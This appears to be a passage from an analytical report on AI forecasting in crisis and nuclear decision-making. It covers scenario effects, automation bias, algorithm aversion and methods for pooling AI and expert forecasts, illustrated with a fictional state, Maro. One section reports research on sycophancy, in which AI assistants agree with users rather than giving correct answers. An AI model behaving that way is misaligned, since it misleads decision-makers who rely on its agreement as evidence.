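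Naming specific possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same case of fever and headache, with a reminder that many diagnoses were possible. 20% ordered a brain scan when the reminder named only sinusitis, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions. A staff may therefore influence what a leader does by choosing which possibilities to mention, even if it recommends nothing.

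A leader can't correct for this by halving every total, because the size and even the direction of the error can vary with the question. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found cases in which people's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 100%, which support theory doesn't allow.

### What scenarios did to political experts

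Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent almost 20 years scoring political experts' forecasts, tried scenario exercises on some of them. One, held around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, asked whether Canada would break up. The experts first gave probabilities for a few basic outcomes, and these added up to 100%. Then they worked through detailed branches, with different combinations of separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and bad feeling between the two sides. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the branch probabilities added up to 158% on average.

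Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 209%. After they adjusted these to total 100%, their estimates still differed from their original ones, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

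A second exercise dealt with the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006) reports that the exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, and that foxes who specialised in the country concerned did worst. Specialists may be more prone to this error because they know enough to make every scenario believable. An analyst who has studied Velania for 20 years can think of a reason for almost anything its president might do.

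Making the probabilities add up to 100% doesn't fully solve the problem. In the prime minister's case, 30% for the four kinds of attack and 85% for no attack add up to 115%. Scaling both down proportionally still leaves an attack at 26%, so most of the inflation remains.

These results cover only two topics, and Canada's survival doesn't prove that it was unreasonable to give its break-up a higher probability. Still, the loss of accuracy is more worrying than the faulty arithmetic, because these were experts working on questions in their own field.

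### Synthetic foresight

*GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (Johnson, 2026) applies similar concerns to nuclear crises. James Johnson, a strategic studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen, uses *synthetic foresight* to mean the use of AI to simulate an adversary's intentions, the ways a crisis could escalate and imagined futures. Traditional scenario planning was meant to prepare leaders for surprise, not to tell them what would happen. Johnson fears that leaders will mistake imagined futures for predictions when AI systems present them with probabilities and convincing pictures. He expects this confusion to create three dangers.

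#### Remote escalation comes to seem normal

If a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American ships in the Taiwan Strait, planners may start to regard that response as standard in a crisis. Once the response is in the contingency plans, later officials may assume it will happen, even though nobody remembers deciding to assume it.

The psychological experiments give this some support, since imagining an event can make it seem more likely. They don't show that the effect lasts for years or spreads through a defence ministry. Johnson also notes that analysts have traditionally avoided predicting rare disasters, because such predictions usually turn out wrong and damage their reputations. Machines don't have this incentive, so they may raise unlikely dangers too often, but they may also mention one that a cautious analyst would have left out.

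#### Ambiguous acts look hostile

The second danger is that an AI system will give an unclear signal a confident label. After American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran attacked a US base in Qatar in a way that Johnson says was designed to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but he suggests that an AI system might have classified the attack simply as aggression.

It might have, particularly if its designers had given it only two labels to choose from. But this is a guess, because nobody tested the system on the case. A language model with access to the news could have processed the same commentary on Iran's restraint that everyone else was reading, and might have repeated it.

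#### Both sides act on their simulations

Johnson illustrates the third danger with a story set in 2028. An American system called Starfire gives an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that the Chinese activity could be a drill, but the admiral decides that waiting is too risky and raises the alert level. A Chinese system classifies the American alert as preparation for an attack and puts the chance of one at 91%. China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire counts the mobilisation as further evidence of a coming strike and raises its estimate to 95%.

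This is a performative prediction of the kind described earlier, with a forecaster on each side. The story also contains an error of reasoning. Raising the probability from 82% to 95% raises the odds from about 4.6 to 1 to 19 to 1. That would be justified only if China were about four times as likely to mobilise if it had been planning a strike as if it hadn't. But China mobilised because of the American alert, and would probably have done so in either case. The mobilisation is therefore very weak evidence of China's original plans, although it may have made war more likely by putting missile crews on edge. A staff could guard against this error by recording which enemy moves came after its own and asking whether an enemy with peaceful plans would have made them too.

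#### What the argument rests on

Johnson illustrates his theory with two fictional scenarios and does not test it in an experiment. He wrote the scenarios with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, partly to examine how such models portray a crisis. The second scenario, set in South Asia in 2029, follows a similar pattern to the first. An Indian system misreads fuel convoys that match Pakistan's annual exercise. Johnson says he isn't predicting specific events and accepts that well-designed systems in well-run institutions could encourage restraint instead.

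Johnson's evidence on human misjudgement comes from earlier research, and much of it is strong. But nobody has shown that AI-written scenarios cause leaders to make these mistakes, or to make them more often than human-written ones do. Johnson's story of an admiral who ignores his intelligence officer is fictional, so it isn't evidence of this either. The arithmetic of the five-step story also applies here, since the outcome depends on a wrong forecast, a trusting admiral, a visible alert, a frightened rival and a second mistaken system. The full sequence is therefore unlikely, though with nuclear weapons involved even a 1% chance would deserve attention.

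One piece of evidence counts against the idea that an admiral would rush to act on a machine's forecast. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, which Johnson cites, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Johnson worries that such caution could be dangerous when speed matters, which is possible.

### The case for scenarios

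Governments have often failed to imagine what an adversary might do. In 1973, a two-page story about the limited war Egypt was planning could have exposed the false assumption behind Israel's confidence, even without a probability attached.

Experts attached to a theory seem especially likely to need this kind of challenge. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017) found that professional observers of world politics with strong theoretical commitments and a preference for settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Such people may also be slow to see that the next crisis could go more than one way.

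Unpacking can therefore correct an estimate as well as inflate it. The Stanford doctors with the short list may have underrated appendicitis because nobody had mentioned it. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend listing the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis, which may reduce overconfidence. An AI system would be good at this. If Maro's defence minister is sure that the Velanian fleet is only exercising, the staff can ask it for the five best explanations that don't involve an exercise, without risking their careers by proposing them themselves.

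Training in scenarios has also improved forecasts. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a forecasting project that gave people less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. He calls it a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases worked. This seems to contradict Tetlock's results on Canada, but the training also told forecasters to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100% and warned them against predicting too much change. The experts on Canada added up their probabilities only after the branches had influenced them.

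#### Seeing the crisis from the other side

Holmes and Wheeler, two scholars of international relations, argue that AI's detached analysis could help leaders understand a rival and find room for restraint. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their view that AI can help to work out a rival's several motives. Because AI can't feel fear or trust, they want it to support human judgement rather than replace it.

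The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why scenarios that offer several motives might help a leader. Nikita Khrushchev might have put Soviet missiles in Cuba to prepare for an attack, to protect the island from invasion, to offset the American lead in missiles or to gain something to bargain with. Each motive suggests a different response. An American president could easily see only the first and would then be likely to rely on threats, while one who also considered the others might look for something to offer.

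RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. These arguments are no better tested than Johnson's. Thinking hard about a rival's role may not help much in predicting its decisions, as Green and Armstrong found with people. A machine that feels no fear may also underestimate how much fear influences the rival, which may be why reviewers thought the simulated Russia in the Arctic wargame seemed too rational.

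A list of innocent motives can also mislead. Support theory implies that listing four peaceful explanations for Velania's ship movements would make peace seem more likely, even if none of them were true. Including the right explanation on the list may not prevent misjudgement, as Eli Zeira's error in October 1973 showed.

#### Who benefits?

The effect of a scenario probably depends on who reads it. Johnson's *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* suggests that flexible leaders (foxes) and doctrinaire ones (hedgehogs) will differ in how they trust, question or override the same machine advice. Tetlock's scenario exercises largely failed to open the minds of hedgehogs, who had the most to gain from considering other futures, and confused foxes, who already considered many.

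The number of scenarios may also matter. Johnson worries mainly that a system would present one dominant scenario with great authority and make a leader more rigid. Tetlock's experts worked through many scenarios and ended up believing too many of them. An AI system can cause either problem, depending on whether staff ask it for the most likely future or for 20 possible ones.

#### The missing experiment

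No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how AI-written scenarios change the probabilities that leaders or their advisers assign to a crisis. The studies of AI in wargames mostly measure what the models do, and the older psychological studies used short texts written by people.

A ministry could run a useful first test in an afternoon. It would randomly divide its officials into four groups and give them all the same evidence about Velania. The first group would get only this evidence. The second would also read an AI-written scenario of a blockade, the third a blockade scenario written by a human analyst, and the fourth both the AI's blockade scenario and an equally detailed AI-written scenario in which the crisis fades. Each official would then estimate the probability of a blockade and decide whether to call up the reserves.

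If the scenarios contained no new facts, any difference between the first two groups would come from the story itself. The third group would show whether a human analyst's story had the same effect, and the fourth would show whether a peaceful story cancelled it. With 15 officials in each group, the test would detect only large effects, so several allied ministries would do better to run it together.

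## Do decision-makers rely on AI forecasts too much or too little?

A vivid scenario can change a leader's estimate without her noticing, but she has to decide how far to believe a forecast. No published experiment appears to have measured how heads of government make that decision. Studies of other people have found both too much reliance and too little. Some members of the public follow a machine even when they could have seen that it was wrong, while senior officials tend to question a judgement more when they know it came from AI than when it came from a person.

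Trusting machines too much and trusting them too little have both led to deaths. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Military practice had favoured the automatic settings. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

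Whether people rely too much or too little on AI forecasts depends on how good the forecasts are. Suppose one of Maro's analysts puts the chance of a blockade at 10%, sees an AI forecast of 30%, and settles on 15%, a quarter of the way towards the AI's figure. That shift is too small if the system is usually more accurate than she is, and too large if the system has no skill.

### Following a machine that is wrong

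Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

How often people switched after AI advice varied with their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people come closest to trusting it the right amount.

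The curve is weaker evidence for the last part of that conclusion. It shows how often people switched answers, but some switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so a fall to 16% could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. Few participants were also near the top of the scale. The average background score was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

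The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring the error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, where people could check the answer, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the comparison group switched to the wrong answer.

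Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but timing may also have contributed to it, because the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

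Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so the description was no guide to accuracy. A vendor could exploit the same habit by advertising its system as extensively tested.

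The study also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials, far more often than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The public's total was 718 of 1,592 trials, and the AI should have been right in about half of the 1,592, or 796. If all 718 were algorithm aversion, people would have rejected correct advice 90% of the time while following wrong advice 18% of the time. The 718 probably include many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

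For strategic warning, the most important form of automation bias is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, and neither experiment could test it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A system that calls a blockade unlikely every month will almost always be right, so Maro's staff could come to trust it for that reason alone and stop looking at the harbour.

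### Rejecting a machine that is better

The best-known evidence of algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person.

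Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. People making estimates and forecasts, such as a song's place in the charts, gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who forecast regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

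These results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg's generally had not. People are also more willing to choose a machine's judgement over a stranger's than over their own. A leader with long experience, her own view and a memory of the last false alarm has every reason for aversion that these studies identified. A junior analyst with a deadline and no record of the system's mistakes is more likely to trust it too much.

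Aversion to AI forecasts after a visible mistake is a particular problem when the forecasts are probabilities, because a critic can call a 20% forecast a failure whenever the event happens. If ministers switched off the warning system described earlier after its third false alarm, they would lose warnings that are useful even though most of them are false.

### How officials have responded

In the most relevant study of senior decision-makers, British officials were wary of AI. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, carried out the study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, mostly intelligence analysts and other officials,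 and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials about a threat to an election.

In the exercise, officials examined the output of an imaginary AI system much more closely than they usually examine intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. They thought its findings could justify further investigation, but would need support from other sources to justify high-stakes action. A forecast of what Velania's president will do depends heavily on his motives, so they would presumably have trusted it less than a report that his ships had moved.

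The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful, and the system they were judging sorted information into categories rather than forecasting a rival's decision. They also knew that AI had produced the finding, which may be much less obvious in real reports. Participants generally agreed that a final assessment would rarely need to say more about AI than that analysts had used it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts reduce the technical measures to the model's accuracy and consistency, and then to one confidence rating, to help them word the assessment.

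A minister who reads that a blockade is "unlikely" may not know how much of that judgement came from AI. Her scepticism about AI can't protect her if the analyst who wrote the sentence trusted AI too much. This matters more as agencies let AI help draft their key judgements, which the CIA plans to do.

The leaders who slowed down to question AI advice in the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan wargame weren't necessarily relying on it too little. Spending six hours on questions does little harm when the forecast covers 90 days, but could do a great deal when it covers tomorrow morning. A single simulation can't show whether leaders would be as patient in a real crisis.

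#### Decisions to use force

The Australian National University ran a project from 2022 to 2025 on AI in decisions to go to war. Its final report, Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, includes a survey by Paul Lushenko of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They generally trusted AI, but their trust depended on factors such as human oversight, non-lethal use and international regulation. The survey recorded attitudes to imagined systems, so officers who say they trust AI might still demand a second source before acting on it, as the British officials did.

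Erskine worries about over-reliance and names two dangers. Leaders may feel that using an AI system relieves them of some responsibility for a war. They may also treat its output as a single, certain answer when the question has no such answer, which she calls the "risk of predicted permissibility". For example, a government might claim the right to strike first because an attack on it is imminent. An AI forecast that put the chance of attack at 82% could make that claim look settled, even though lawyers would still disagree about what counts as imminent and perhaps nobody would know how the system reached its figure.

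This argument is about what could happen, and the CETaS exercise gives some reason to doubt that it happens easily. But the exercise was about an election, and a cabinet that already wants to strike may be much less demanding of a forecast that supports striking.

Jenny Davis, a sociologist on the project, wants subject experts to make these decisions, rather than technicians or the machine. Experts are better able to notice when a system has misinterpreted a treaty or misidentified a ship. But Logg's professionals were also experts, and they did worse because they ignored useful advice.

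### Does AI advice improve human forecasts?

AI advice can improve people's forecasts, but many people use it so badly that they do worse than the AI would alone. The main early evidence of a benefit comes from *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024). In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six numbers that would be known by the end of the year, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea.

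One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that refused to make forecasts. Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one, a difference between the two assistants that could easily have been due to chance.

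One odd question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the results. Without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. That is more in line with what one would expect, but Schoenegger and colleagues removed the question only after seeing the results.

It is still strange that the poor assistant helped at all. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of commercial flights in operation on 31 December, its answer was 46% too high. Yet people who used it had an average error on that question less than a tenth of the control group's. Most people have no idea whether the answer is 2,000 or 2 million, so even a poor estimate can save them from an enormous error. If this explains the result, it gives Maro's prime minister little reason to rely on a poor adviser. She already knows that the chance of a blockade lies between 0% and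 100%, and an estimate 46 percentage points too high would not help her.

The study can't confirm that explanation because it doesn't isolate why accuracy improved, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out. The study also had no group without any AI. Before modern chatbots, a system that combined people with statistical models had already beaten its human-only baseline.

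#### A later test with newer models

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared forecasters who had AI help with unaided people and with the AI alone. The pilot study used 30 Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants worked in teams of three but gave their own forecasts, and some teams had access to one of four models. Ming later sorted the forecasters who had AI help by how they had used the AI.

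| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 assisted forecasters averaged about 0.136, slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. A ministry that compared its analysts' forecasts before and after buying the system might see a small improvement and miss that the analysts were making the system's forecasts worse.

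The people who used AI to check a guess scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. The most successful group explored what could make the forecast wrong and let the model handle the data. They scored better than each of the four models, though not quite as well as the market price.

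These groups are tiny, and people were not randomly assigned to them. The nine best forecasters may have already been good at forecasting, and that skill may have shaped how they used AI. They also scored much higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

Another 30 people used a model that asked questions and withheld its answers. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it successfully, compared with nine of the 42 who had ordinary models. But those who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction at only about 1 or 2 out of 10. If an agency bought such a system, its analysts might use a different one without saying so.

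#### When everyone asks the same model

Good AI advice to each analyst can still mislead the person who reads all their forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that many people may privately consult the same authoritative source. Suppose five of Maro's analysts put the chance of a blockade at 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 20%, an average of 12%. Each then sees the same AI forecast of 40% and moves halfway towards it. Their average rises to 26%, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 15 points to 7.5.

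The prime minister sees a higher estimate and closer agreement, and may think that five people have independently found new evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether group forecasts become less accurate for this reason and found no consistent sign that they do. But their participants could use the assistant as much or as little as they liked, and none of the questions was about a secret decision, where the model might mislead everyone in the same way.

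### Does a better explanation signal a better forecast?

A good explanation is a weak sign of an accurate forecast, and people are poor at recognising which features of an explanation indicate accuracy. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 55,000 explanations that people wrote for their forecasts in a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. They used a language model to score each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using base rates or oversimplifying, then combined these scores into one and compared it with forecasting accuracy.

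For the explanations that people had also rated, the correlation with forecast accuracy was 0.07 for the human ratings and 0.23 for the language model's scores. If these measures followed bell curves, choosing the forecast with the higher-rated explanation would pick the more accurate of two forecasts about 52% of the time with the human ratings and about 57% of the time with the model's scores.

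The human raters seem to have been impressed by length. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of word count, but that measure was almost unrelated to accuracy. Staff who attach a 12-page explanation to an AI forecast may therefore make it more convincing without giving the prime minister any better reason to believe it.

Explanations are more useful for judging a forecaster over many questions than for judging a single forecast. Over many questions, the correlation with accuracy rose to 0.40 for human ratings and 0.50 for the model's score, though a forecaster's past accuracy was a better predictor than either. The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the best. In a second set of data, however, people's ratings of individual explanations did about as well as the model's score.

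These results may not hold for explanations written by AI. A person who cites a base rate has usually made an effort to find it. A language model can produce a base rate, two counterarguments and a paragraph on uncertainty for any forecast, including a bad one. If developers train their systems to write explanations that score well, Karvetski and colleagues' markers could become much less useful.

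#### Agreement and persuasion

An AI system may also tell its user what she wants to hear, which is called *sycophancy*. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five leading AI assistants. They traced part of it to training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them over a correct one.

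Suppose Maro's defence minister believes the Velanian fleet is only exercising, and asks an AI assistant whether he is right. If the assistant agrees 95% of the time when he is right and 80% when he is wrong, its agreement should raise his confidence from 50% to only 54%. He will probably feel much surer than that. Sycophancy might also explain why Ming's participants did so badly when they used AI to check a guess, but the study didn't test for it.

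AI can also change the mind of someone who disagrees with it. In June 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI systems had out-persuaded expert humans, including champion debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). They measured persuasion, not whether people's beliefs about a foreign government became more accurate. If a system could argue equally convincingly for a 10% or a 40% chance of a blockade, the prime minister would learn nothing about Velania from being convinced.

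## How should an AI forecast be weighted against expert judgement?

Maro's AI forecaster gives a 10% chance of a blockade within 90 days, and the government's senior Velania analyst gives a 40% chance. The prime minister can combine the two into one probability, a step forecasters call *pooling*. The right weights depend on how large each one's errors have been, how often the two make the same mistakes, and whether one has evidence the other lacks. The analyst's rank and years of study matter less, because experts' forecasts have proved surprisingly inaccurate when scored.

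### The expert's record

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes Tetlock's long study in which 284 political experts made about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as economic growth and the risk of war between states. *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the project, explains that the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

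Tetlock's study may understate what experts can do. He had to promise them anonymity, and nobody won or lost in public, so they had little reason to try their hardest. Collins adds that other people did even worse than the experts. Still, the experts who most disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field. So the Velania analyst's confidence is no better a reason than his title to give his judgement most of the weight.

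Later work measured how much forecasts can improve with better methods. From 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament for five research teams. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, gained about 10% each from recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets. Its statistical method of combining their forecasts added 35% over a plain average. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together, but the statistical method clearly helped more than any other change.

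#### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret material. People have repeated the claim since, usually applying it to superforecasters.

The best evidence that superforecasters are more accurate than intelligence analysts comes from a study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, reports that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the intelligence agencies' internal prediction market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. Both writers work for Good Judgment, but they concede that the winning pool included regular forecasters as well as superforecasters, and that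 there are no data directly comparing superforecasters with analysts. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he can't have seen the full results.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* points out that the 34.7% is a difference in Brier scores, not in how often the forecasters were right. A forecaster who always gives the true outcome a 60% chance scores 0.16. To score 34.7% lower, she would have to give it about 68%.

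In 2022 the consultancy Arb published the main critique on a forum. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) argue that part of the gap came from the way the project combined its forecasts:

| How the project combined its forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Weighted pool, pushed towards 0% or 100% | 34.7% better |
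| Prediction market | About the same |
| Plain average | Notably worse |

Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

The analysts may not have been forecasting in their own fields either. According to a comment on Arb's review, the analysts chose which questions to answer, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the rouble. The study therefore can't show how well a Velania specialist forecasts Velania, but it does show that outsiders without secret information can beat analysts who have it, if someone combines the outsiders' forecasts well.

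Comparisons with written intelligence are harder still, because reports often use words instead of probabilities. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had five analysts estimate the probabilities that reports implied, and concluded that the agencies' prediction market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes that conclusion. The five analysts' estimates had average Brier scores ranging from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them. If the Velania analyst writes only that a blockade is "a real possibility", the prime minister's staff will be weighting their own guess at what he meant.

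### Pooling two probabilities

The simplest method is to average the two forecasts. Another is to average their *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is 1 to 9 and 40% is 2 to 3. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

√(1/9 × 2/3) ≈ 0.27, or a probability of about 21%.

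| Method | Chance of a blockade |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 25% |
| Average of log-odds | 21% |
| Average of log-odds, counting the AI twice | 17% |

These results are close, but the method matters much more when one forecast is near zero. If the AI said 0.1% and the analyst 20%, the simple average would be 10% and the log-odds average 1.6%. A forecast of exactly 0% would make the log-odds average 0% whatever anyone else thought. Maro can't check whether its AI can tell a 0.1% chance of war from a 2% chance, so it shouldn't let a tiny number from the AI cancel a serious warning. It could use the simple average, or set a minimum for each forecast before averaging log-odds.

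#### Weights from past errors

In 1969 J. M. Bates and C. W. J. Granger worked out the weights that give the smallest expected squared error. For an AI and an expert, the AI's weight is

(σe² − ρσaσe) / (σa² + σe² − 2ρσaσe),

and the expert gets the rest. Here σa and σe are the typical sizes of the AI's and the expert's errors, and ρ is the correlation between them. The formula assumes that neither forecaster is consistently too high or too low.

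If the expert's errors are typically one and a half times as large as the AI's (σa = 1, σe = 1.5), the results are:

| Correlation of errors | AI's weight | Pooled forecast from 10% and 40% | Typical error of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 19% | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 12% | just under 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 3% | 0.98 |

When the expert's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the expert's forecast should get almost a third of the weight even though it is less accurate, because the two sets of errors partly cancel out. When the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the expert's forecast adds almost nothing.

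The pooled forecast in the last row is, surprisingly, lower than either original because the calculation assumes that the expert and the AI usually err in the same direction and that the expert errs further. If the expert's forecast is far above the AI's, then the AI's is probably too high as well. But a small mistake in estimating the correlation could reverse that conclusion, so a government would be wise to keep both weights between 0 and 1.

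#### Ten models are not ten opinions

Maro's staff might ask ten AI models instead of one and find that all ten say about 10%. If the models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent models. A thousand of them would be worth only 1.25. This is the same formula that reduced 40 questions about one crisis to about two.

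Weighting the ten models and the analyst equally would give about 13%. If the analyst is as accurate as any one model and makes unrelated mistakes, the ten models should together count as 1.2 forecasts to his one, which gives 23% or 24%. Staff can avoid most of this error by averaging the models first and then combining the result with the analyst's forecast.

Human analysts also share mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine answers in six datasets. In five, people agreed with each other more than with the machine, even after allowing for chance. The first AI forecast may therefore add more to a group of Velania specialists than another specialist would, but a tenth AI forecast adds very little.

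#### What does each forecaster know?

Past errors are no guide to whether the analyst has seen a secret report this week. The right answer to the same pair of forecasts can change completely depending on who has which evidence:

| Evidence | Chance of a blockade |
|---|---|
| Both have the same evidence but judge it differently | 21–25% |
| The AI has all the analyst's evidence and more | 10% |
| The analyst has all the AI's evidence and more | 40% |
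| They have separate evidence, and the base rate is 2% | 78% |

The last figure is higher than either forecast because the AI and the analyst have both found reasons to raise a low base rate. The AI's evidence multiplies the odds by about 5 and the analyst's by about 33, so together they raise the odds from 1 to 49 to roughly 3.6 to 1. This holds only if both have judged their evidence correctly and none of it overlaps. Real cases usually fall between the rows, because both will have read much of the same news.

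Forecasting teams often allow for separate evidence by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%, which they call *extremising*. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used the formula

p¹·⁵ / (p¹·⁵ + (1 − p)¹·⁵)

on almost 700,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. He also gave more weight to people with good records and to those who updated often. The result was more accurate than any of the more complex models he tested.

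However, extremising could be dangerous for rare events. It would lower Maro's 25% to 16%, even if the analyst and the AI had each found separate evidence of a blockade and the true figure was 78%. The formula starts from 50%, but a forecast for a naval build-up should start from the base rate of 2%. The formula would also turn a pooled 2% chance of war into 0.3%.

### Tests of combining people and machines

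IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested whether people could forecast geopolitical events better with help from statistical models. Berger and colleagues later used its data to test a rule called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. Under this rule, a person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person decides.

If two people are each right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of the three is right 83% of the time. That is better than the AI alone or a majority vote of three people, which is right 78% of the time. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, its vote with the two people is right only 87% of the time, because they overrule too many of its correct answers.

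The rule was right 10.4 percentage points more often than a three-person majority on the competition data, which covered 52 questions and 111 people, and it needed 28% fewer people. It gained 4.5 points on 422 ForecastBench questions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the machine. But the machine alone did better than the rule on both datasets and on the other four, which covered skin cancer, fake videos and criminal rearrest.

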